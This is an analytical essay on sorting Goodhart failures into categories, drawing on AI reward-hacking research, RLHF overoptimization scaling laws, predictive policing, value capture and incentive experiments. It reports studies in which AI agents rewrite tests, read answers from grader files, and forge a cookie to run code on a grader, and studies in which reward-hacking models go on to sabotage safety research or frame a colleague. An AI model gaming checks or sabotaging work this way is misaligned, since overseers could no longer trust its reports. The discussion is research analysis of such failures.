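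The adversarial column is the hardest to fill because it depends on whether the AI system has a goal of its own. If the system simply maximizes its reward, the only optimizer is the one the developer runs, but if it uses the reward to reach its own goal, it is a second agent. Either kind of system might rewrite the same test, so that behavior alone doesn't show which kind it is. Deception seems the best match for the adversarial category, but even that is uncertain because some of Quan and colleagues' examples come from models instructed to sabotage a task.

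Sorting reward hacks by location helps an engineer decide which component to inspect. For example, if an agent has rewritten its tests, the engineer should check which files it can edit.

Sorting by behaviour suits monitoring, because an observer can often do it from a log alone. Thaman checked the automatic labels by hand, agreeing with 47 of 50 flagged runs and finding no missed exploits in 50 unflagged ones. Sorting by behaviour can also expose weaknesses that an average hides. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of good and flawed answers, sorted into 13 patterns. One model preferred the good answer 74% of the time overall, but only 21% of the time when the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats.

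However, a behaviour label doesn't establish that a Goodhart failure occurred. In one of Thaman's runs, an agent copied the correct answers from a file meant for the grading program. Its high proxy score was accurate if the goal was a correct list, but misleading if the goal was to learn whether the agent could find the answers itself.

Sorting by mechanism requires more information, such as what would have happened with less optimization or without the intervention, but it can help a developer predict what will happen when conditions change. For example, a developer who only chooses among existing answers will not face the padding problem until a model or a rival starts writing answers to score well. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which depends on whether two rewards ever rank policies in opposite orders, would not distinguish these situations.

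A tampering rate measured under Thaman's scheme is not comparable with one measured under the scheme of Quan and colleagues. Thaman's "tampering" includes editing a verifier, rewriting a scoring script and altering environment settings, which Quan and colleagues divide among reward tampering, evaluation gaming and environment exploitation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, recommends against combining distinct forms of reward hacking into one rate. Its own list of forms includes neglect of unmeasured qualities, which Smith called tunnel vision in 1995.

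## Which categories do documented cases fall into?

In 2019, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggested that someone sort a set of documented Goodhart failures into the four categories, which might test the categories or reveal better ones. It listed several sources of examples, including Wikipedia's article on perverse incentives and a public list of AI systems that had exploited their objectives.

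*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports about 60 examples on that list. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. By 2023 the list had more than 70, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which adds that most clear cases came from toy environments. Contributors probably send in the most striking cases, so even sorting the list perfectly wouldn't show how common each category is.

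### Has anyone done the sorting?

Nobody seems to have published a case-by-case sorting of this list or a similar one, so there is no figure for how often two people would choose the same category.

The closest attempt, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, uses a newer collection, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The collection contains 3,632 runs in which AI agents exploited flaws in 331 computer tasks after a prompt encouraged them to. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* assigns four of the collection's eleven exploit types to a category. It classifies hollow implementations and faked outputs as extremal, reading the expected answers out of the checking program as adversarial, and following the letter of a task but not its intent as causal. It leaves the labelling of individual runs to future work.

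These four labels are doubtful. In each type, the agent passes a check without producing the intended work, so all four look causal. The paper's definition of adversarial failure, in which an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, would also cover every exploit in the collection. *EvalSafetyGap* more cautiously treats failures of language models as "candidate analogues" of the four categories, and says the taxonomy can be used to devise tests but not to establish which mechanism caused a failure.

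There is some evidence on how well raters agree about simpler questions. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two AI judges both labelled 681 of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. The steps they cited as evidence typically spanned about a third of a run, so a rater can't always judge a run from a single line. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), AI judges that sorted runs into types of hack agreed more about which runs were suspicious than about which type each one was.

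People disagree too. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave two people 100 pairs, each made up of a strategy and a rule amendment, and asked whether the strategy exploited the same loophole the amendment had closed. The two people agreed on 83% of the pairs. If each had said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Choosing among the four categories seems harder than answering that yes-or-no question, so agreement could well be lower.

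### A measured curve and its categories

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI (2022), is the most detailed attempt to match measurements to the categories. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize a language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is the proxy, M. The goal, G, is what people want, which is expensive to measure.

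Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold score served as G, and they could compute it for any answer.

They optimized the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

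Best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and both vary by method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, and the second can't be right near zero, where its slope would be infinite. But they proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

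With larger proxies, β fell smoothly and gold scores were better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had less effect on over-optimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both the gains and the losses occurred at far higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

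Developers often add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as a model moves away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They then assigned parts of the curve to categories. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attributed the difference between its slope and α to regressional failure. They expected the β term to be mostly extremal, because optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. They expected causal failures to look like regressional ones, and thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures.

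For example, if α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, best-of-n would give the following results.

| d | n (approximate) | Proxy score | Gold score | Shortfall read as regressional | Shortfall read as extremal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 150 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

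This division is an interpretation, because the shape of the curve can't show how much of the shortfall is extremal. In the first row, a third of the shortfall counts as extremal even though someone has only picked the best of about six ordinary answers, which can hardly be outside the range the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the gold score could fall because of errors that don't follow a bell curve, which would make the decline regressional.

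The decline under best-of-n cannot be causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because best-of-n only selects among answers that the model has already written.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for three methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimization appeared with all three, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

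Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this rule continued to hold, repeating the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

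Their theory explains the height of the peak but not the decline after it. The proxy in it is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality, given the comparisons. Choosing answers by such an estimate never lowers their expected quality, so extra optimization would be useless at worst. The theory therefore doesn't help decide whether the decline is extremal.

### Seven cases

The table below applies the four earlier tests to seven cases. "Yes" means the loss would largely disappear if someone made the change the test describes, such as selecting a high proxy value instead of producing one. The last column shows how much error would remain.

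| Case | Proxy | Goal | Causal | Extremal | Adversarial | Regressional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Game score | Finishing quickly | Yes | Unclear | No | Little |
| Taste for sugar | Sweetness | Health | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some |
| Longer answers | Reward model's score | Quality | Depends on the method | Depends on what length does | No | Some |
| Test tampering | Tests passed | A working program | Yes | No | Unclear | Little |
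| Airline tickets | Destination on the ticket | Passenger's real destination | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| Stroke prediction | Recorded diagnoses | Strokes | No | No | No | All of it |
| Essay grading | Software's score | Good writing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some |

Designers wanted an AI agent to finish a race in the boat-racing video game Coast Runners as quickly as possible, and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Krakovna and colleagues describe how it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Picking the highest-scoring race from a set of ordinary human races would presumably have produced a boat that finished, so the failure is causal.

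The extremal test is harder to apply. Suppose a boat scores 300 by finishing the race, while a boat that circles earns 30 points every ten seconds and so reaches 300 after 100 seconds. Keeping the score within its usual range would not guarantee a finished race, but keeping the boat's behaviour within its usual range would. Krakovna and Kumar classed this failure as extremal because circling is so unlike the intended behaviour, but by that standard almost any new exploit is extremal.

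Garrabrant called the human taste for sugar extremal, and the case meets the test for that category, because people who ate only as much sugar as their distant ancestors did would avoid most of the harm. The case is also causal, because choosing the sweetest wild fruit would have been fairly harmless, and the harm came when people learned to make much sweeter food. Food companies that compete on sweetness may cause some of the harm, and that part would be adversarial.

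Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, and they use answer length to illustrate two categories. The failure is extremal if longer answers really are better up to a point and the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond it. They call the failure causal if length and quality are correlated only because they share a cause, such as how informative an answer is. A researcher could test which is true by padding answers of ordinary length and asking people to rate them.

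The optimization method matters too. In the shared-cause case, the failure is causal under reinforcement learning but regressional under best-of-n, which only selects.

**Test tampering.** *Good Benchmarks* (2026) cites *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, a June 2025 post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), coding models that had first learned from example solutions always overwrote the test specification, while those trained only by reinforcement learning relaxed the test's inputs or targets. In an early version of *Incident-Arena*, the designers forgot to include a task's submission criteria, and Claude Opus 5 forged a cookie and sent the grading machine a file that made the machine run the model's own code.

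These cases are causal, because a program that passes a test probably works, but may not if the model rewrote the test. They don't meet the criterion for extremal cases, because passing every test is an ordinary result. Whether they are adversarial depends, as before, on whether the model had a goal of its own.

Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed the later amendments, gave a language model the rules and a scoring scheme, and trained it to score highly without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments. In a simulation of drug patents, it first found a loophole that the United States closed in 2003, then one that a court restricted in 2013.

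In the airline simulation, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. The model's recommendations included "hidden city" tickets. Suppose a flight to the traveller's destination costs $300, and a flight that stops there on its way to another city costs $200. Someone who buys the cheaper ticket and gets off at the stop saves $100 and scores 150 instead of 50. This isn't a failure for the traveller, but for the airline it is both causal and adversarial, because a passenger has changed the destination on the ticket without changing the real one.

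The experiment also lets us apply something like the causal test to the developer. With the same number of attempts, plans sampled from the model before training matched 54% of the amendments, so a developer who only selected among existing plans would also have found most of these loopholes. The exploits didn't depend on extreme scores either, since many low-scoring plans late in training used them. The experiment was a simulation run by another language model, so it doesn't show that the plans would work against a real institution.

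**Stroke prediction.** *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which don't cause strokes. The records showed who had received a diagnosis, so the model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk of a stroke, but doctors would record 90% of strokes in the first patient and 50% in the second. Their risks of a recorded stroke are 1.8% and 1%, so a prevention programme that selects patients by that risk will favour the first.

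Nobody has intervened on the records, reached unusual values or gamed anything, so the whole error is regressional. But it isn't random noise, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

**Essay grading.** Thomas and Uminsky also discuss software that grades essays on features such as length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish with many sophisticated words scores well, which is a clear causal failure. The case in the table is less clear. Essays by students from mainland China received higher marks from the software than from expert human graders, possibly because the students had memorized passages. The failure is causal and adversarial if they memorized them to score well with the software, but regressional if they just tend to write long essays with advanced vocabulary.

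### Where informed readers disagree

More information would settle some of these questions. Interviews with the students could show why their essays scored well, and the padding experiment could show how length affects scores.

No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements. In the argument about sugar, Garrabrant and the critic agreed about the facts of nutrition, but Garrabrant took the goal to be health and the critic took it to be calories. The critic's own example of a broken proxy was artificial sweeteners, which provide sweetness without the calories.

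The dispute over whether Lewis's explanation of the tallest players is regressional or extremal also came from the definitions, since both sides were picturing almost the same scatter plot.

The labels for test tampering differ for a similar reason. Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* uses "adversarial" only for an agent that pursues a different goal through the proxy, and classes tampering as causal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* requires only that an optimizer exploit the gap between the proxy and the intended goal, so its label can apply even when the agent's own goal is unknown.

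Ben Pace first classified the power example as adversarial, then changed his mind, and finally returned to adversarial. The case involves both kinds of uncertainty. Knowing whether the staff were deliberately flattering their manager would help. But if they agreed out of habit, someone would still have to decide whether habitual deference counts as exploiting a proxy.

Anyone who sorts the public list should therefore tell the raters, for each case, who the regulator is, what the goal is, and which options were available. The raters also need to know whether an "extreme" case means an unusual score or unusual behaviour. Otherwise two raters could agree about everything that happened and still choose different categories.

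## Which failures fit none of the four categories?

Raters who agree on the goal and the available options may still find a failure that none of the four definitions describes. A failure counts as a fifth mechanism only if it is a Goodhart effect, in which optimization makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse, and only if the existing categories can't cover it without stretching their definitions.

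### Metrics that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Officers can only discover crimes in places they visit, so their patrols shape the records used to direct later patrols.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one area and black balls for crimes recorded in another. Each day the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides which area an officer visits, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The goal, G, is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The proxy, M, is each area's share of recorded crime.

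If the two areas have identical crime rates and start with one recorded crime each, their shares of the patrols eventually settle, but every split is equally likely, including 90% to 10%. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although the correct split is about 48% to 52%.

This can take a very long time. If records never expire, both areas start level and we ignore chance, the first area's share falls to 10% only after the second area's records have multiplied by about 31 billion. When areas are this similar, early luck is the more realistic danger. The shift is faster when the areas differ more or records expire sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing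 each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with the higher rate, although its correct share was 56.7%.

Residents' crime reports don't depend on where police patrol, so they weaken the loop. In the 10% and 11% example, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. All these results come from models where officers and residents record crime at its true rate, so they don't show how large the error is in any real city.

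A police department that checks its predictions against its own records will not notice the problem. Once one area gets all the patrols, all newly discovered crime is recorded there too, so the predictions look perfect.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. Suppose officers make 900 visits to one area and 100 to another, and find a crime on 10% of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. If the department discards 90% of the crimes from the first area and 10% from the second, it keeps nine from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

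The remedy works by removing the effect of patrols on the records, which suggests that the failure is causal, since patrols raise recorded crime without raising crime. But the department isn't trying to raise recorded crime. It selects an area by its record, and that selection changes the next day's record. Manheim leaves such loops off his list of multi-agent failures, but adds that when they arise in AI systems trained through self-play, they are also a case of model insufficiency, a type of extremal failure. The extremal label fits policing poorly, because the loop can start from ordinary values.

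The causal category therefore covers feedback loops only if it is broadened to include selection that alters later data. Even then, its definition describes a single step and leaves out the repetition that turns a lucky first week into a lasting error.

### People who come to want the metric

In some cases the goal itself changes, whereas a feedback loop changes only the proxy's data. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two friends on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners because they had not reached the daily targets on their fitness trackers. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

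In Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions. Using a proxy isn't value capture if the person keeps checking it against what they value. For example, someone who aims for a step count, checks after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drops the target if they don't is still pursuing health.

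Suppose an evening at the opera is worth 8 to someone and adds 2,000 steps to their tracker, while a long walk is worth 3 and adds 12,000. They choose the opera at first, but switch to the walk once the step count has replaced their original goal. By that original goal they have lost 5, and the failure looks causal, because they raised the step count in a way that did not raise what they cared about. But nothing has gone wrong by the new goal, since the proxy is now the goal and the discrepancy between them is zero.

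Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to the optimizer's intended goal but doesn't specify when the optimizer must have intended it. The answer matters differently in three versions of value capture:

- An academic still claims to value truth and understanding, but judges each article by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture. The original goal survives, so the four categories apply as usual.
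- Someone enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about money. The original goal has gone, and whether there is a failure depends on which goal we use.
- A student who has not yet worked out what they want from a legal education adopts the law-school rankings as a shortcut. There was never a settled goal for the rankings to depart from.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler have run experiments on what they call surrogation, which closely resembles the academic's case. In surrogation, a manager who works with a measure of a strategy starts to act as if the measure were the strategy. If the manager would still name the strategy as the goal when asked, surrogation explains why people fail to notice a Goodhart effect, but it doesn't need its own category.

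Nguyen's main evidence is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of the US News & World Report rankings of American law schools. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Their administrators may have kept their values and only responded to incentives, which is a familiar adversarial failure. In online discussions, prospective students mostly seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. This is hard to establish, because employers also care about the rankings, so a student who only wants a good job has reason to follow them. Nguyen's other example partly avoids this difficulty, because no concrete reward was involved. Governments became very keen to rise in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, though they may have wanted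 the prestige.

If people do replace their goals in this way, then in the career example pursuing the proxy destroys the goal it stood for, a mechanism that none of the four categories describes. The student's case falls outside the definition, because the relationship between a proxy and a goal cannot collapse before the goal exists.

### Fines that replace a sense of duty

Incentives may also change the motives of the people they target. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children after the four o'clock closing time. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine after week 16, and the researchers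 kept counting for four more weeks.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The increase took a few weeks. The average at the six centres fell to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then rose to 11.3 in the second and 14.2 in the third.

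Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. Once there was a fine, they concluded that it was the worst they could expect, and gradually tested how late they could be. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* sets out the more famous explanation, which economists call crowding out: most parents had come on time because they thought it was right, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

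For example, suppose that staying longer at work is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt of being late feels as bad as losing 20. The parent comes on time. A fine of 10 should make lateness less attractive, as bad as losing 30. But if paying the fine removes the guilt, the parent loses only 10 by being late, and so stays at work. If the guilt doesn't return when the fine ends, neither guilt nor a fine deters the parent from being late. Both explanations predict that lateness will persist after the fine, so we can't use the averages to determine which is right.

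Some people doubt the study itself. In a blog post, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a correspondent named Nick Brown objects that the number of children at each centre seems to stay the same for 20 weeks. This objection is weak because, as a reader replied, the paper gives one enrolment figure per centre and makes no claim about weekly attendance. Brown's stronger point is that when the economist Ariel Rubinstein tried to check the study, Gneezy and Rustichini promised to put him in touch with the centres but then lost the list of names.

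Gneezy and Rustichini later repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), an unpublished draft, reports that lateness again rose where there was a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. That is slightly surprising if the fine replaced a sense of duty, since families who were seldom late presumably had more of it to lose. But they may also have had less need to be late. The second study makes the result more credible, though an independent team's field experiment would be stronger evidence. The blog post's readers also discuss an online survey in which people expected fines to make them more punctual, but such predictions are weaker evidence than how people respond to real fines.

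The direction of the effect may vary between people. The working paper *Fee vs Fine* contrasts the day-care result with research suggesting that people tend to obey rules because they are rules, in which case a fine could strengthen their motivation.

Whatever the explanation, the day-care case doesn't fit the definition of a Goodhart effect. The managers wanted fewer late pick-ups, and they measured this directly by counting them. The count tracked their goal throughout and showed that the policy was failing.

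Crowding out could still cause a Goodhart failure elsewhere. Suppose a school starts paying teachers for exam results, and some of them stop helping pupils with anything outside the exam, which they used to do out of duty. Exam results then become a worse guide to how much pupils learn. The adversarial category comes closest, because agents are responding to the regulator's use of a proxy. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, an incentive only adds to the agent's existing goal, whereas here the payment also removes part of it. The category can include this case if we extend the model to let incentives remove part of a goal. If people instead changed their behaviour because they learned something from the incentive, their goals are the same and the model doesn't need this change.

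### Training that changes the optimizer

Training a language model on a flawed reward can change how it behaves on tasks unrelated to that reward. Anthropic researchers reported this effect in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, their models also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors in separate tests.

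Later experiments have given mixed results on how general the effect is. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with publicly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst results, a 7-billion-parameter model acted as an AI trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules, and it did so 65% of the time. Its average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was only 12.8%, and a version trained on tasks without the loopholes also became slightly more prone to misbehave.

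Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no spread. They trained two large models on a more varied set of coding tasks and did not tell them about the loopholes beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, and often did so on unfamiliar tasks, but their misbehaviour on the same six tests stayed close to zero or no worse than before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and developed little general drive to cheat. This counts against the suggestion in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training on shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. But they concede that their training may have been too weak to produce this effect.

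In the experiment that matters most for classification, Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the way to pass. As the model began to cheat, its misbehaviour on other tests increased, but runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. In a second version, they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never cheated.

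During training, the proxy (tests passed) diverged from the goal (a working program) in the same way in both versions. The two failures are identical if we look only at that divergence, and both belong in the causal category. Yet one model went on to misbehave elsewhere and the other mostly didn't. That difference came from what else the training changed, so no description of how the proxy departed from the goal can explain it.

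A third version suggests that developers can't easily predict those other changes. Before the training, Jose and Stastny gave the model about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the ordinary cheating models, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

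The four categories lack a mechanism for this spread of misbehaviour, which depends heavily on the model and the training. The best case for fitting it into an existing category assumes that the developer wants a model that behaves well everywhere and treats a high training score as evidence of one. The score has then failed as evidence, and the failure would be adversarial by Demski and Garrabrant's argument that a search can turn up a program with its own goals. But an assistant that frames a colleague in a test isn't exploiting the developer's proxy, because the test doesn't reward it for doing so. It is also unclear whether a model that misbehaves in some tests has acquired a stable goal.

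### Incentives that are wrong only along the way

Most Goodhart failures get worse with more optimization, but some would disappear with enough of it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* distinguishes rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards whose highest point is right but whose slope misleads an agent on the way there. In its example of the second kind, an AI agent was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the attempt, and the designer had not set a penalty for it. The agent was often penalized inside the room and rarely succeeded, so it learned to leave at once.

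Suppose an agent earns 8 points after penalties for crossing the room, loses 5 for a failed attempt, and gets 0 for leaving. A perfect navigator would always cross, as the designer intended. But an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts averages −3.7 points per attempt, so it does better by leaving. Trying to cross scores better than leaving only if the agent succeeds more than 38% of the time, and an agent that always leaves gets no practice at crossing.

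The same post gives a similar example of a tax in which earning more than $50,000 raises the rate on a worker's whole income. Someone earning $50,000 would take home more only if their income rose above about $52,900. A small raise therefore isn't worth accepting, even though the highest earners still take home the most.

The navigation failure meets Garrabrant's test for a causal failure. Among the agent's ordinary attempts, those that cross the room score highest, but leaving raises the score from −3.7 to 0 without crossing it. If we treat take-home pay as the proxy for productive work that a government offers workers, the tax example is both causal and adversarial, because the workers respond to that proxy with goals of their own.

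The four categories can cover misshapen incentives, but only if their definitions are loosened somewhat, because more optimization would help in this case. The agent by the exit scored 0 when 8 was possible, and a better optimizer would have done exactly what the designer wanted.

### Fixed goals and fixed optimizers

| Failure | What optimization changes | Closest category | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
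| Predictive policing | The data behind the proxy | Causal | Absorbed by stretching |
| Value capture that replaces a goal | The optimizer's goal | Causal, judged by the old goal | Missing mechanism |
| Value capture before a goal has formed | Which goal forms | None | Outside the definition |
| Day-care fines | Parents' motives or beliefs | None | Outside the definition |
| Crowding out where there is a proxy | The agent's goal | Adversarial | Absorbed by stretching |
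| Misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking | The optimizer's behaviour elsewhere | Adversarial | Missing mechanism |
| Misshapen incentives | Neither the goal nor the optimizer's motives | Causal | Absorbed by stretching |

The two missing mechanisms both involve changes to something that Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model holds fixed. In that model, a regulator chooses among states whose goal values are fixed. The choice can turn out badly, but it cannot change the regulator's goals or what kind of optimizer the regulator is. Value capture changes the goals, and training on a flawed reward can change the kind of optimizer. Two of the other cases, predictive policing and crowding out, also involve something the model holds fixed, but the existing categories can cover these cases if read broadly.

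Ossification, which also fitted none of the categories, is different again, because it doesn't start with anyone's optimization.

For AI systems, the fixed-optimizer assumption is fairly easy to relax. The developer's goal stays the same while the model changes, so we can still judge the new model by that goal. We can ask how the proxy diverged from the goal during training, and separately how training changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. In Jose and Stastny's first two versions, the proxy diverged from the goal in the same way, but training changed behaviour on other tasks differently.

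Relaxing the fixed-goal assumption is harder. Always judging the outcome by the goal someone had when they adopted the proxy would count the career example as a failure, as most people would want, but it would also count many changes for the better as failures. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of climbing harder routes, and was miserable. Nguyen then started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as possible, and enjoyed it far more. By the original goal, that change could count as a failure. To call the career change a loss and the climber's change an improvement, we need a view about which goals are worth having, and a classification of proxies does not provide one.

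## Can a classification be made complete by construction?

A single counterexample shows that a list of failures is incomplete, but showing that the list is complete takes an argument, because failing to find a counterexample isn't enough. Garrabrant didn't need such an argument, since "(at least) four" left room for more. Manheim does, because the 2019 paper refers to the "completeness" of its list of single-agent failures (regressional failure, two kinds of extremal failure, and causal failure). The paper never argues that the list is complete, though two of its passages might support that claim.

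One passage relies on Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Manheim infers that a regulator whose model is simpler than the system will control it imperfectly, so optimization failures are inevitable. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the four kinds cover every failure.

In the other passage, Manheim divides failures into those where the agent's objective no longer aligns with the goal (regressional and extremal) and those where the relationship between actions, metric and goal has changed (causal). This division might well cover every failure, but the regressional and extremal entries cover only noise, omitted factors that dominate after optimization, and changes of regime that nobody had observed. The model that predicted recorded strokes instead of strokes had none of these problems, because its error was systematic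 and affected ordinary patients. The list includes that case only if "noise" means any error at all.

### Structure, function and randomness

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz gives an argument for completeness. The post, from the research organization Convergence Analysis, sets out ideas by Justin Shovelain that grew out of earlier work on drawing Goodhart problems as causal diagrams. In such a diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. In the basic diagram, I → G → M, the optimizer controls an intervention (I), which affects the goal (G), which in turn affects a measure (M).

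A full description of a causal diagram has three parts:

- **Structure:** which variables there are, and which arrows connect them.
- **Function:** the formula that gives each variable's value from the variables with arrows into it.
- **Randomness:** the probability distribution of the unknown influences on each variable.

An optimizer that knew all three parts of the diagram, and could do the necessary calculations, could work out which intervention gives the best expected result. So an optimizer that chooses badly must be wrong about at least one of them. Mateusz treats a failure to calculate as another kind of ignorance, so it doesn't need its own category. The typology is complete because the diagram has only these three parts.

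Mateusz also gives three reasons the optimizer may be wrong. It may have learned something false (a learning failure). It may have learned something true that went out of date before it acted (a transfer failure). Or its own intervention may have disturbed what it had learned (a non-interference failure). Combining these three reasons with the three parts gives nine cells.

For example, suppose a school notices that pupils who do more homework learn more, so it sets everyone more homework and checks the effect with exams. The table shows nine ways this could go wrong. For the bottom row, suppose a pupil learns one unit for each weekly hour of homework up to some limit, but gives up and learns nothing if the school sets more. The school believes every pupil's limit is five hours, so it sets five. If half the pupils have a limit of four and half have a limit of six, the average limit is still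 five, but average learning is only 2.5 units, compared with 4 if the school had set four hours.

| What the school is wrong about | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Keen teachers set more homework and also taught better, but the homework itself taught nothing | A new app supplies the answers, so homework no longer teaches anything | Pupils stay up late to finish, and tiredness, which the school never considered, reduces learning |
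| Function | Homework always did harm beyond five hours, but the school assumed that more was better | A longer school day means that homework now does harm beyond three hours, not five | Teachers have so much to mark that they stop writing comments, so each hour teaches less |
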